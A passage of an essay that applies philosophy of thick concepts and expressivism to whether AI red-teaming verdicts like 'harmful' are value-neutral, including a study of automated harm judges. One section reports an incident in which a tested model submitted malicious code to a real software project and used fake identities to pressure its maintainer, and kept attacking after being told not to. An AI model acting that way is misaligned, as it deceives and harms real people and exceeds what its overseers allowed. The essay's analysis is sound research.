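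"Unacceptable" requires the most judgment. A hospital might accept a chatbot that discusses drug overdoses, because nurses need the information, while a school might reject the same chatbot. The two could agree about every harm, probability and uncertainty and still reach different verdicts, because each must also decide which risks are worth tolerating for the benefits.

### Taking the evaluation back

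So far the evidence for an evaluation has been an analysis of what the words mean, and an analysis can read more into a word than speakers mean by it. One check that linguists and philosophers use is to apply the word while denying the evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of calling mockery "cruel and not bad in any way for it", which sounds like a contradiction.

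The verdict words give different results in this test. It is natural to say "The story contains no refusal phrase, and isn't bad in any way for it". It is also natural to say "The story breaks rule 4, and isn't bad in any way for it", because a rule can be silly. But "The story is harmful, and not bad in any way for it" sounds wrong, and with "unacceptable" in place of "harmful" the sentence makes no sense.

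The result for "harmful" depends on who suffers the harm. "Chlorine is harmful to bacteria, and not bad in any way for it" sounds fine, because the speaker grants that chlorine is bad for bacteria but doesn't count that against chlorine. When the sentence names no victim, listeners assume that the victims are people who matter. "Harmful" therefore seems to convey two evaluations, that something is bad for someone and that this counts against it.

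Another check is to use the word without asserting that it applies. The encyclopedia discusses "chaste", a word that many people avoid because they reject the idea that sexual restraint is a virtue. They are reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", but also to say "Isolde isn't chaste", to ask "Is Isolde chaste?", or to begin a sentence with "If Isolde is chaste". A speaker can use any of the last three without claiming that Isolde is chaste, but the word apparently still conveys approval.

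"Unsafe" works much the same way when a firm applies it to sexual content. A novelist who sees nothing wrong with explicit love scenes can comfortably ask whether a scene is explicit. She will probably be more reluctant to ask whether it is unsafe, or to agree that "if it's unsafe, the filter should catch it", because she would seem to be conceding that love scenes are the sort of thing that threatens people.

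She can still use the word without endorsing the firm's rules by writing "unsafe under their policy", using scare quotes, or saying it in a certain tone of voice. She might also say "Whether or not the scene is unsafe, there's nothing wrong with it", which follows one of the encyclopedia's patterns for "chaste". People already use "not safe for work" this way, often about things they enjoy. The word "unsafe" on its own in a table of results gives readers no such signal.

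### Is the evaluation in the meaning or the use?

On the most widely held view, which the encyclopedia calls the Semantic View, the evaluation is part of the meaning of a sentence with a thick term. This explains why "cruel and not bad in any way" sounds contradictory. The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen holds instead that the evaluation comes from how people use the word. When someone calls a show lewd, their main point is to describe the show. Speaker and audience normally take the disapproval for granted, because everyone knows that people who use the word mostly disapprove of such things. Flatly denying the disapproval sounds odd, but a speaker can set it aside with some preparation. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a person complains that a carnival wasn't lewd and hopes it will be next year.

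If disapproval is part of the meaning of "unsafe" and explicitness is not bad, then the verdict on the novelist's love scene is false. On Väyrynen's view, the verdict could be true, and the novelist would be objecting to the firm's choice of word.

Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter tested ordinary speakers' judgments with what linguists call a cancellability test, which Willemsen explains in a *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. A speaker uses a term and then takes back the evaluation, and people judge whether the result sounds contradictory. If the evaluation were only implied, as "I have to work" implies turning down a party invitation, the speaker could take it back without contradiction. In *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (2020), Willemsen and Reuter report that speakers could not cancel the evaluation in negative thick terms but could cancel it in positive ones. After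 three follow-up studies, they concluded that the best explanation was a difference in the social norms for praise and criticism.

If this result carries over to red teaming, the evaluation is harder to separate from "unsafe" than from "safe". A company could call a model safe and add that it means no praise, but it could hardly call a rival's model unsafe and add that it means no criticism. Whether the result carries over is a guess, because people who label outputs all day may have developed their own ways of using these words.

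Willemsen and Reuter took the findings of their later paper, *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (2021), to support the Semantic View. This interpretation is disputed in the encyclopedia, with good reason. The experiments tested only blunt denials, which Väyrynen also expects to sound bad. They did not test gentler denials, such as the remark about the carnival, on which the two views differ. An explanation in terms of social norms also fits better with the idea that the evaluation comes from how a word is used.

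Väyrynen's view seems the more plausible one for "unsafe" as firms apply it to sexual content, since people already use the label while rejecting the disapproval. "Harmful" may carry an evaluation even on his view, which concerns only the overall evaluation that counts against the thing described. The encyclopedia notes that his view allows other evaluations to be part of a word's meaning, and "worse off" looks like one of those. Someone who calls something harmful without disapproving of it, as people do with chlorine, is still saying that it is bad for somebody. It is disputed whether even this can be split into a description and a separate evaluation.

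### A real case, word by word

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, models acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, then used fake identities it had created to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute was measuring hacking skill and had not tried to provoke this behaviour, but its staff still had to decide what to call it, as a red team would.

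Some of their descriptions can be confirmed from a log alone, such as the number of runs and the fact that the model opened accounts under invented names. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions violated its terms of service, which is a verdict of the "breaks rule 4" kind.

"Unsanctioned", the most prominent word in the reports, is harder to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains it as going beyond the intended scope of the test. What the testers intended is a fact about them. But AISI says it had not specifically told the model to avoid manipulating people, because this had not seemed necessary. To know what was outside the scope, the model had to work out what the testers would have wanted, and people usually do this by asking what would be reasonable.

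"Deceive" is less evaluative than it sounds. To deceive people is to try to make them believe something false, and a poker bluff does that without being bad. Whether an act is deceptive does depend on what the deceiver believes, which was unclear here because Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

In the institute's October follow-up report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this by replaying the case in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four edits, the model more often than not answered, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with all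 16 edits. When they added a further section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. A second team with the same access could check all these counts, however it judged the model's conduct.

The follow-up report also contains evaluations. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 types of justification that they judged "clearly invalid". For example, the model found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was himself an AI, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Calling this inference invalid rates it as bad reasoning. But the rating applies standards of logic and evidence that even strict defenders of value-free science accept.

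Anthropic went further in October and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Dishonesty is a clear example of a thick concept, and "dishonest, and not bad in any way for it" sounds much stranger than the same phrase with "deceptive". The news outlet Semafor instead criticized the conduct for breaking a rule, citing Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, under which Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Someone who thought the rule too strict could agree that the model had broken it, but would find it harder to agree that the model had been severely dishonest.

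"Severe" adds a judgment of degree. Anthropic compared the case with one in which the same model had uploaded malicious software to a public library. It found the dishonesty worse this time but the overreach somewhat less severe, partly because the model had first tried permitted methods and a mistake in its instructions had made success almost impossible. Readers can confirm both facts from the log, but the log can't show that these facts make the overreach less bad, because that is a judgment about excuses, of the kind people make about one another.

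AISI's statement that it found no evidence of real-world harm also involves a value judgment. Anthropic says that the model's actions "impacted" real people, and both statements can be true if an impact need not be a harm. But the maintainer presumably spent time dealing with people who did not exist. Someone who thinks that being manipulated leaves a person worse off, even when the manipulation fails, could accept everything in the log and still say that the maintainer was harmed.

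## Can the description in "harmful" be separated from the evaluation?

A red team that wanted to remove the value judgment from "harmful" would have to replace the word with a description that used no value terms and covered exactly the harmful outputs. Judges could then report which outputs fit the description and let readers decide how much to object to them. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether such descriptions exist, mostly using "rude", "cruel" and "courageous" as examples. They were not writing about chatbots, so applying their arguments to harmful outputs is an extrapolation.

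### From facts to "rude"

In *Moral Arguments*, Philippa Foot (1958) offered "rude" as a counterexample to the view, held by many philosophers of the 1950s, that facts alone never commit anyone to an evaluation. On that view, two people could agree on every fact about an act and still reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken. Foot suggested that behaviour is rude if it causes offence by indicating lack of respect. To call it rude is to condemn it, though mildly. Yet someone who admits that a remark caused this kind of offence cannot deny that it was rude. If he insists that rudeness consists of walking slowly up to a front door, he is talking about something else rather than offering an unusual view of rudeness.

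If this inference works, it is the most direct way to reach a neutral verdict, because a judge could criticize an output as harmful based on facts that anyone could check. Foot thought that people also can't choose what counts as harm. A man who calls torture permissible has to answer the objection that torture does harm, and he can't answer it by deciding for himself what harm is. Likewise, a judge can't clear a chatbot that persuaded someone to drink bleach by declaring that poisoning isn't harm.

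Her main opponent was R. M. Hare, who thought that value judgments guide action and that no description does so by itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* recounts his 1963 reply, which used an ethnic slur for Germans. By the same reasoning, "he comes from Germany" would entail the slur, and since the slur expresses contempt, anyone who knew where the man came from would have to despise him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which something is an overt sexual display, therefore "lewd", and therefore bad in a certain way. Many people accept the premise and reject the conclusion, so something must be wrong with the steps between them. Hare thought that "rude" could have a neutral sense, which a speaker might signal with scare quotes, and that only this sense follows from the facts. The novelist who sees nothing wrong with love scenes could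 say the same about "explicit, therefore unsafe".

Hare also described a schoolboy who hit another boy for spitting in his face. When the teacher called the blow rude, the boy grinned and agreed. Hare took the grin to show that a person can call something rude without thinking worse of it. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, has a better explanation. The boy could think that rudeness always counts against an act and also that his opponent deserved it. This is why "it is sometimes right to be rude" is worth saying, while "it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant" is not.

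Hare's argument from the slur also proves less than he needed, because refusing to use a word doesn't make it false of anything. Both encyclopedias give the example of someone who hates the word "prune" but is still eating a prune if she is eating a dried plum. They cite Foot for the comparison, but she said that rejecting "rude" was different. She thought a man could reject the whole practice of etiquette, and then arguments with him about rudeness "would not so much break down as never begin".

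Even if her inference works, it only helps a red team declare outputs harmful. "It poisoned someone" may be enough to make an output harmful, but to declare an output harmless, a judge needs a condition that every harmful output meets. Poisoning is not such a condition, since a chatbot that leaks a woman's medical history can harm her without poisoning anyone. It is also doubtful that the premise about rudeness is free of evaluation, because a person has to know what respect requires before he can notice a lack of it.

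### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell argued in 1981 that, for some value words at least, no value-free description could cover all and only the right cases. His argument has become the standard case for entanglement, the claim that nobody can pull the description and the evaluation apart. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If the description in a value term could stand apart from the evaluation, the description alone would fix which things the term covers.
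2. An outsider could then learn which things those are, and apply the term correctly to new cases, without grasping why the people who use it care.
3. No outsider could do this.
4. So the description and the evaluation cannot be separated.

McDowell's outsider is much more detached than an ordinary sceptic. An atheist can often predict what believers will call blasphemous because he can imagine caring about it, and McDowell did not dispute this. His outsider has to make such predictions "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007) quotes the passage at length and pictures an anthropologist who watches a foreign community in an extremely disengaged way. Bernard Williams, who repeated the argument in 1985 and coined the term "thick concept", thought that an anthropologist must at least grasp the point of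 the community's words in imagination.

The main reason to believe step 3 is that people struggle to say what the things under a thick term have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* repeats some examples from Margaret Little. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease somebody who is easily hurt, or to overlook a person when sending out party invitations, but a spinal tap isn't cruel, although it is painful. A list for "harmful" might include a false story about a bank, a leaked medical history, and a diet plan for a girl with anorexia, though the same plan might be good for her father. Their common feature seems to be that somebody ends up worse off, and "worse off" is a value term.

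Philosophers call a value term shapeless if the things it covers have nothing in common that anyone can state without value terms. Shapelessness would explain why the outsider fails. He has to judge new cases by their similarity to old ones, and the only similarities that would help him are evaluative.

Putnam tested "causes deep suffering" as a description of "cruel". Surgeons before anaesthesia caused great pain, but they were not normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop her from fulfilling her talent may be extremely cruel, even if she never feels any pain. "Suffering" is also not simply a neutral word for pain. Describing "harmful" as "leads to injury or loss of money" fails in a similar way, since it covers a beginner's guide to skiing and the rules of poker but not a leaked medical history.

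Putnam concluded that statements can't be sharply divided into facts and values. "Cruel," for example, can condemn a schoolteacher or explain, in a history book, why people rebelled against a king. He thought a statement could be correct and well supported without being purely descriptive, so he did not regard such statements as matters of opinion. If he is right, a verdict of "harmful" can be both a finding and a value judgment. It still wouldn't be value-neutral, because to apply such a word discerningly, a judge must be able to adopt, at least in imagination, the point of view from which the harm matters.

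Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members use only their own thick concepts and never ask whether these are good ones to have. They can know that an act falls under one of their concepts, but when they begin to reflect, they may abandon the concept and lose that knowledge with it. A safety team that has worked together for years might be a little like this. Its members know which outputs are "unsafe", but when the novelist asks why love scenes are on the list, they have to answer with thinner words such as "bad" and "ought". They probably wouldn't lose any knowledge, though. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people may be able to keep a concept after they stop approving of the values behind it.

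Those who accept entanglement must explain how a word can evaluate and describe without having two parts. Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compare thick concepts to colours. Red is a way of being coloured, but nobody can say what must be added to "coloured" to get "red", and perhaps "brutal" is related to "bad" in the same way. The comparison is helpful but limited, because an act can be both brutal and selfish, while nothing can be both red and yellow all over.

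### Taking "harmful output" apart

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, defend separability by accepting step 3 and rejecting step 1. They concede that McDowell's argument works against an older kind of analysis that Hare and others proposed. On that analysis, to apply the word to a thing is to say that it has features A, B and C and is bad for having them, where A, B and C completely fix what the word covers. In their view, the description can instead fix only part of what the word covers, and the evaluation fixes the rest.

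One of their two patterns leaves the good-making or bad-making features unspecified. Suppose one person says a just distribution is an equal one, and another says it is one that matches people's merits. On the older analysis, they would mean different things by "just". Elstein and Hurka say both mean that a distribution is good because of features it has as a distribution, but they disagree about which features those are. The description still limits what the term can apply to, so anyone who calls helping a stranger "distributively just" has misused it.

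They do not discuss AI, but their pattern is easy to adapt:

An output is harmful if certain features of how it affects people make it bad. The definition does not name these features, but any output that has them is bad.

A judge who calls a reply harmful because it contains a split infinitive has misused the word. But the definition doesn't settle whether the leaked medical history counts as harmful. If one judge counts only bodily injury as harm and another also counts lost privacy, they are disagreeing about a single concept, and surely it seems that way to them.

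Jonathan Dancy, who thinks the description and evaluation in thick concepts can't be separated, objected that he could not understand how a term might have too little descriptive meaning, since any amount is enough to be the whole meaning of some term. Elstein and Hurka reply that a term with only that descriptive meaning would be a different term. If you delete the evaluation from the definition above, the remaining description covers every output that affects anybody, including a good joke and a reliable soup recipe.

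Their other pattern places a second evaluation inside the description, and they think it suits most virtues and vices. Courage involves accepting harm, or the risk of it, for goods that outweigh it. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because, on this account, what they defended was worth dying for. A man who dies rather than hand a robber a nickel is foolhardy. To tell the two apart, a person has to judge what is worth dying for. The same pattern applies to the corrupted young talent. If cruelty means causing some evil out of desire for it or indifference to it, and a wasted talent is an evil, then the act is cruel whether or not it hurts.

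Adapted in the same way, the second pattern gives:

An output is harmful if it is bad because it tends to leave somebody worse off than she would otherwise have been. Any output that has this tendency is bad for that reason.

"Bad" here evaluates the output, and "worse off" evaluates how someone's life goes. The chlorine example separated these two evaluations. Elstein and Hurka stress that an embedded evaluation also matters outside the term that contains it. For example, if a judge decides that losing her privacy leaves a woman worse off, that decision bears on how much compensation she should get.

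The patterns can be combined, for example by replacing "tends to leave" with an unspecified relation between the output and the harm. People can then disagree about whether an output must be likely to hurt someone to count as harmful, or need only help a person who wants to hurt someone. Wan and colleagues' labelling guideline in effect uses one relation for fake news and another for weapons.

The word "any" may be too strong. A frank answer about overdoses could be terrible for a desperate teenager and useful on a hospital ward. Stephan Burton's analysis of thick concepts allows for this. On his account, an output would be harmful if it were bad because of some particular instance of its effects on people, even if other instances of the same effects were not bad. Elstein and Hurka want to keep the general rule, so they would presumably include the reader and the setting among the features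 that make the answer bad.

Brent Kyle thinks that thick concepts are thin ones that the listener fills in, much as a listener can take "Chuck is ready" to mean that he is ready to party or ready for work. On this view, "kind" means roughly "good to someone as an end". By the same method, "harmful" would mean something like "bad for someone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Kyle's rough analysis of "courageous" also fits many reckless acts. "Bad for someone" seems to fit "harmful" better than that analysis fits "courageous", but a judge must still decide what is bad for people.

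### What a red team would gain from separability

Even if the separabilists are right, that would do little to show that verdicts are neutral. On each of these newer analyses, a judge who knows everything in the description still has to make an evaluation before she can tell which outputs the word covers. The analyses survive McDowell's argument because their defenders accept that the outsider would fail. They say he fails because he doesn't know which features are bad-making, or which lives go worse.

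A red team that replaces "harmful" with a neutral description relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Descriptive Equivalence, the assumption that for every thick term, someone has or could acquire a value-free description that covers the same things. In the older two-part analysis, such a description is part of the word's meaning. Elstein and Hurka drop that claim for the thick concepts that matter in ethics. They draw no conclusion about safety verdicts, but it follows that a judge can't get a neutral criterion for harm just by analysing what "harmful" means, whichever side is right about separability. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) reach a similar conclusion about AI benchmarks in *Making Intelligence*, arguing that "intelligence" is also a thick concept.

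Separability would still be useful, because it helps people say exactly what they disagree about. Simon Blackburn's example is "cute", as some people apply it to grown women. A critic wants to say that the word describes a childlike, unthreatening manner and expresses admiration that the manner doesn't deserve. Blackburn thinks she can say this only if the description and the evaluation are separable. The novelist objects to "unsafe" in a similar way, since she accepts that her scene is explicit but denies that this is a fault. People who believe description and evaluation are entangled may also be able to allow such criticism, because they can accept that "cute" always implies something about a childlike manner, as long as this isn't all the word describes.

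### A classifier as the outsider

All this assumes that McDowell was right about the outsider, and the support for step 3 is mostly an intuition about an imaginary person. Blomberg finds the argument remarkably weak for one that philosophers invoke so often. Hare denied the step, writing in 1997 that even a hard-bitten person who didn't admire kindness could predict whom others would call kind. Blomberg objects that Hare assumed what was in dispute, that "kind" already has a descriptive sense for this person to learn. Hare's hard-bitten person also predicts by working out what other people will admire, which McDowell's outsider is not supposed to attempt.

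A trained classifier looks like a better candidate. Its developers collect outputs that people have labelled harmful or harmless and adjust the numbers inside the program until its labels mostly match. They then run it on outputs that nobody has labelled. The classifier presumably doesn't care whether anyone is harmed, and anybody can repeat its arithmetic on the text, whatever their values. If its labels were right for every new output, there would be a value-free rule that covered exactly what "harmful" covers. Step 3 would then be false, which would count against shapelessness. This argument goes further than Hare's, which was about people.

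A defender of McDowell may answer that the classifier learned from insiders. It did, but that doesn't defend step 3, because the outsider was always free to watch how insiders use the word. The answer is more persuasive when the classifier is a language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people explain what they mind and why. It may therefore have learned something like the point of the word. If so, it isn't the outsider McDowell had in mind, and its success wouldn't count against his argument.

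The source of the labels matters more for neutrality. Elstein and Hurka distinguish what speakers think a thick term covers from what it really covers, which depends on what is in fact good or bad. A classifier trained on labels learns what the labellers think the term covers. Its output is best read as a prediction that people like its labellers would call the text harmful. This prediction is value-neutral, like an anthropologist's report that villagers would call a dance lewd. But the red team publishes the verdict that the text is harmful, and to reach that verdict from the prediction, it has to assume that the labellers judged well.

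### Old cases and new ones

Another answer is that a classifier might do well on familiar cases without having mastered the term. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of McDowell, mastery includes applying a word correctly to new cases and recognizing one's own mistakes. Red teaming is a hard test of mastery because its purpose is to provoke outputs that nobody expected.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), published in March by researchers in Germany and Canada, compared the verdicts of four automated judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Meta's Llama Guard 3, with human labels. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four models by five methods and kept the replies that a further automated judge had flagged as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these replies on a scale from 1, an outright refusal, to 5, full compliance. Only 1,437 of them (22 per cent) scored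 3 or more, the threshold for counting as harmful.

The researchers measured accuracy on 2,746 replies, half of them harmful by the human labels, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. On average, the four judges did only slightly better. The HarmBench classifier was right 45 per cent of the time on the Llama-3.1-8B model's replies to undisguised requests. Moving the cutoff for calling a reply harmful did not solve the problem. The researchers checked this with AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen harmful reply than to a randomly chosen harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For one judge on the same model's replies, AUROC ran from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

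The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. One of them was right about only 17 per cent of the replies that the other three had all got wrong. Perhaps they had all learned some feature of wording that usually goes with harmful content but is a poor guide to these replies. The human labellers were far better at applying the criterion to new cases. They had a written scale and had passed a quiz of ten examples. When the researchers checked 90 assignments, they agreed with the labellers on 95 per cent of them.

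Errors like these can change which attack looks strongest. The researchers corrected each reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of its "harmful" labels that people confirmed:

$$ASR_{\text{corrected}} = ASR_{\text{reported}} \times \text{precision}$$

If a judge reports a success rate of 60 per cent and people confirm a third of its positive labels, the corrected rate is 20 per cent. In one of the study's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after correction. That attack tried each request up to 10,000 times, so the judge had many chances to produce a false positive.

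This is good evidence that these classifiers had not mastered the labellers' criterion, but much weaker evidence for McDowell's view. The study included only replies that another program had already flagged, so it mostly lacked the plain refusals that classifiers handle easily. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, where most replies were failures, Llama Guard 3 agreed closely with the human labels.

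A bigger difficulty is that the labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, not whether the content would work or hurt anyone, so malicious code that could never run might still score 5. "Harmful" in *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore meant something close to "gives what was asked", which is largely a matter of fact. Some of the judges' supposed errors may come from applying a different criterion correctly. And if classifiers had trouble with a criterion that hardly involves values, that can't show they lacked the ability to evaluate.

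Pekka Väyrynen makes a related point against shapelessness arguments in general. Even if nobody can say what pains in all kinds of animals have in common without using the concept of pain, it doesn't follow that "pain" is a value term. A word can be hard to replace with other words for reasons unrelated to values, so even a proof that "harmful" has no value-free equivalent would not show that it lacks one because it is evaluative.

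The results also don't establish McDowell's claim that no outsider could succeed. The four judges that failed were programs from 2024, and later ones may do much better.

### If a classifier never made a mistake

A future classifier might label every output correctly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this would not show that its rule was part of what "harmful" means. People used the word "water" competently for thousands of years before chemists discovered that water is H2O. Similarly, a value-free pattern that fits "harmful" could be a discovery about harmful things without being part of the word's meaning. Description and evaluation could then still be inseparable in that meaning.

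Shapelessness would be harder to defend. As the encyclopedia defines it, shapelessness rules out a pattern of this kind, even one that has to be discovered. Its defenders could reply that a formula with billions of numbers in it isn't a pattern in the relevant sense. Any finite collection of outputs has something in common if being on the same list counts, but they deny that harmful outputs share a real similarity that people could understand without value terms. This reply seems fair, but it would matter little to a red team, which could use the classifier's correct labels whether or not anyone understood the rule behind them.

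Elstein and Hurka could accept the perfect classifier. They hold that the things a thick term applies to always share some property that nothing else has, and that finding out which property it is takes evaluation. It would also take evaluation to establish that the classifier never made a mistake, because the only way to do that is to compare its labels with sound judgments about what is harmful. Chemists can correct ordinary speakers about water, since most people will agree that a clear liquid isn't water once an analysis shows that it is something else. If the classifier marked a love scene as harmful, the novelist would have no such reason to give way, and she would want to know who had labelled the training examples.

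## What does a verdict say if evaluations express attitudes?

Expressivists hold that value judgments express attitudes. On their view, someone who calls the novelist's scene harmful is partly expressing disapproval of it, and no analysis of the scene can show that disapproval to be false. This would explain why the novelist needn't accept the classifier's verdict.

### From exclamation marks to loaded words

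In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer defended an extreme version of this view. He argued that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole it. The word "wrongly" works like a tone of horror, and "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to "Stealing money!!" On this view, a judge who writes "The chatbot invented a bank failure, which is harmful" states only that the chatbot invented a bank failure, and expresses disapproval of it.

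On Ayer's view, the judge's verdict expresses disapproval and, like a cry of pain, is neither true nor false. If she instead said "I disapprove of this story," she would be reporting her feelings, and a colleague who saw her laughing at the story could contradict her.

He treated words like "hideous" and "virtue" the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this counterintuitive, because it would mean there is no fact about whether someone committed murder. It would be just as odd if there were no fact about whether bleach is harmful to drink. Most later noncognitivists (the wider group that includes expressivists) therefore gave the meaning of such words two parts.

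Charles Stevenson supplied the pattern. As Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), put it, people use words "descriptively" to communicate beliefs and "dynamically" to express feelings or move others. He thought that moral language mainly moves people, and compared the difference to that between describing a desert and irrigating it. Allan, in *A Defence of Emotivism*, quotes a later definition on which "This is good" means that the thing has certain qualities X, Y and Z, but also expresses the speaker's approval and invites the hearer's. Adapted to red teaming, this gives:

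A red-teamer who writes "This output is harmful" is saying that the output has features X, Y and Z. They are also expressing disapproval of the output and inviting the reader to disapprove of it too.

Facts can settle the first sentence of this definition but not the second.

Simon Blackburn separates description from attitude further. He thinks many supposed thick concepts are only loaded words, descriptions that people habitually use with a certain attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his examples include "frugal", which is usually praise but becomes a criticism of someone whose main job is dispensing hospitality. Similarly, "explicit" could be a complaint from a school and a selling point for a publisher of romances. "Harmful" doesn't shift from criticism to praise so easily, since even a person who wants to do harm is usually trying to make somebody worse off.

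Blackburn sometimes suggests that the attitude is a hint that the hearer works out from the circumstances. But such hints mostly disappear from questions and "if" clauses, and the novelist dislikes even asking whether her scene is "unsafe". Allan Gibbard's suggestion that the evaluation is a presupposition fits her reaction better. A presupposition is something the speaker takes for granted, as someone who asks "Do you regret joining the party?" takes for granted that you joined.

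### A release rule

Suppose a company reasons as follows:

1. If the output is harmful, the release is blocked.
2. The output is harmful.
3. So the release is blocked.

The argument is obviously valid. But the first premise expresses no disapproval, and the company may have written it before the model existed. If "harmful" expresses disapproval in the second premise but has another function in the first, the argument equivocates, like one that uses "bank" to mean a riverbank in one premise and a savings bank in the other.

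Peter Geach and John Searle raised this objection in the 1960s. Philosophers call it the Frege–Geach problem because Geach credited the logician Gottlob Frege with the underlying distinction between a sentence's content and the act of asserting it. Schroeder (2008) stresses in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* that the problem goes well beyond arguments. "Harmful" has to mean the same thing in "Is it harmful?", "It isn't harmful" and "She hopes it isn't harmful" as it does in "It is harmful", although none of the first three expresses condemnation.

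R. M. Hare replied in 1970 that everyone has to explain how the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts. Someone who says "This is not green" isn't calling anything green, yet "green" has its usual meaning. Likewise, "harmful" could contribute the same thing to both premises without expressing disapproval in both. Schroeder points out that this only shows that an answer is possible, and that noncognitivists still have to say what the word contributes.

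In 1984 Blackburn proposed that a conditional expresses an attitude towards other attitudes. On his account, "If the output is harmful, releasing the model is wrong" expresses disapproval of condemning the output without condemning the release. Someone who accepts the conditional and condemns the output but not the release therefore disapproves of her own combination of attitudes.

Mark van Roojen showed in 1996 that this account makes too many arguments valid. On this account, the sentence "It is wrong to condemn the output without condemning the release" expresses the same attitude as the conditional, so it should support the same conclusion. But a press officer might accept that sentence only because mixed messages make the company look hypocritical. Even if she also accepts that the output is harmful, it doesn't follow that the release is wrong.

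### Gibbard's combinations of facts and norms

Gibbard's 1990 answer starts with ordinary belief. Believing that it is raining means ruling out every way the world might be in which it is dry. Gibbard added complete sets of norms, each of which settles what is forbidden, required or permitted in any situation. A value judgment then rules out combinations of facts and norms.

Suppose the case of the chatbot that leaked a woman's medical history involves only two factual possibilities and two sets of norms. Suppose also that "harmful" means only that the leak violates the norms.

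| | Privacy norms: object to any leak of medical records | Suffering norms: object to a leak only if it causes distress |
|---|---|---|
| She finds out and is distressed | Harmful | Harmful |
| She never finds out | Harmful | Not harmful |

A judge who calls the leak harmful rules out the bottom right combination and keeps the other three. She can do this without knowing whether the woman will find out and without choosing between the norms. If she then learns that the woman will never find out, she rules out the top row too. That leaves only privacy norms, so she must accept them or withdraw her verdict.

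The release rule adds another factual question, whether the company blocks the release. Each of the four combinations splits in two, which makes eight. Write H for the six in which the output is harmful and B for the four in which the release is blocked. The first premise keeps every combination in which the output is not harmful or the release is blocked:

$$\overline{H} \cup B$$

That is five of the eight. The second premise keeps only H. Together they leave

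$$(\overline{H} \cup B) \cap H = H \cap B$$

which contains three combinations, and the release is blocked in all of them. Anyone who accepts both premises and denies the conclusion has ruled out every combination there is.

So Gibbard can explain what "harmful" means in a premise that expresses no disapproval. The word picks out the same six combinations in both premises, and "if" determines how they contribute to the first premise's meaning.

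However, the table doesn't show that expressivism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* observes that a realist could use the same apparatus. She would rule out the suffering norms by believing that they are mistaken, much as she rules out rain by believing that it is dry. An expressivist has to add that ruling out norms is a different state of mind from belief, more like making a plan. Gibbard replaced norms with plans in his 2003 version.

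### What does "not harmful" express?

The main remaining objection concerns the word "not". Nicholas Unwin noticed that a report of someone's moral opinion has three places for it. His example was about stealing, but an annotator, Ana, will do as well:

- Ana does not think that giving the reply is harmful.
- Ana thinks that giving the reply is not harmful.
- Ana thinks that not giving the reply is harmful.

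The first is true if Ana hasn't read the reply yet. The second means she has read it and cleared it. The third might be true if she is a nurse and the reply explains how to treat an overdose.

If we replace "thinks that it is harmful" with "disapproves", the first sentence becomes "Ana does not disapprove of giving the reply", and the third becomes "Ana disapproves of not giving the reply". There is no third place for "not", so nothing corresponds to the second sentence. This gap matters in red teaming because most labels are of the second kind. Marking a reply "safe" is more than failing to disapprove of it, since a judge also fails to disapprove of the thousands of replies she hasn't opened.

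Most expressivists fill the gap with another attitude, such as tolerance, and assume that it conflicts with disapproval. Schroeder objects that they would need further attitudes for "and", "every" and "was", and still more for combinations of these, whereas descriptive sentences all express belief. He proposes instead that calling an act wrong expresses being for blaming people for it. This creates the missing place for "not", because Ana can be for not blaming the developer, which is different from not being for blaming it. But he doubts that the proposal can cover tense and words like "might". James Dreier suggests that expressivists need to distinguish indifference from indecision. Roughly, Ana is indifferent to a reply she has cleared and undecided about one she hasn't read.

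On Gibbard's table, "not harmful" keeps the bottom right combination. Critics reply that the table shows that the two labels conflict but doesn't explain why two attitudes should conflict the way two beliefs do. Gibbard, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons answer that everyone has to take some such conflicts as basic. The objection still looks serious, because nothing in ordinary speech suggests that "not" works differently in "not harmful" and "not green".

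### Truth and mistaken labels

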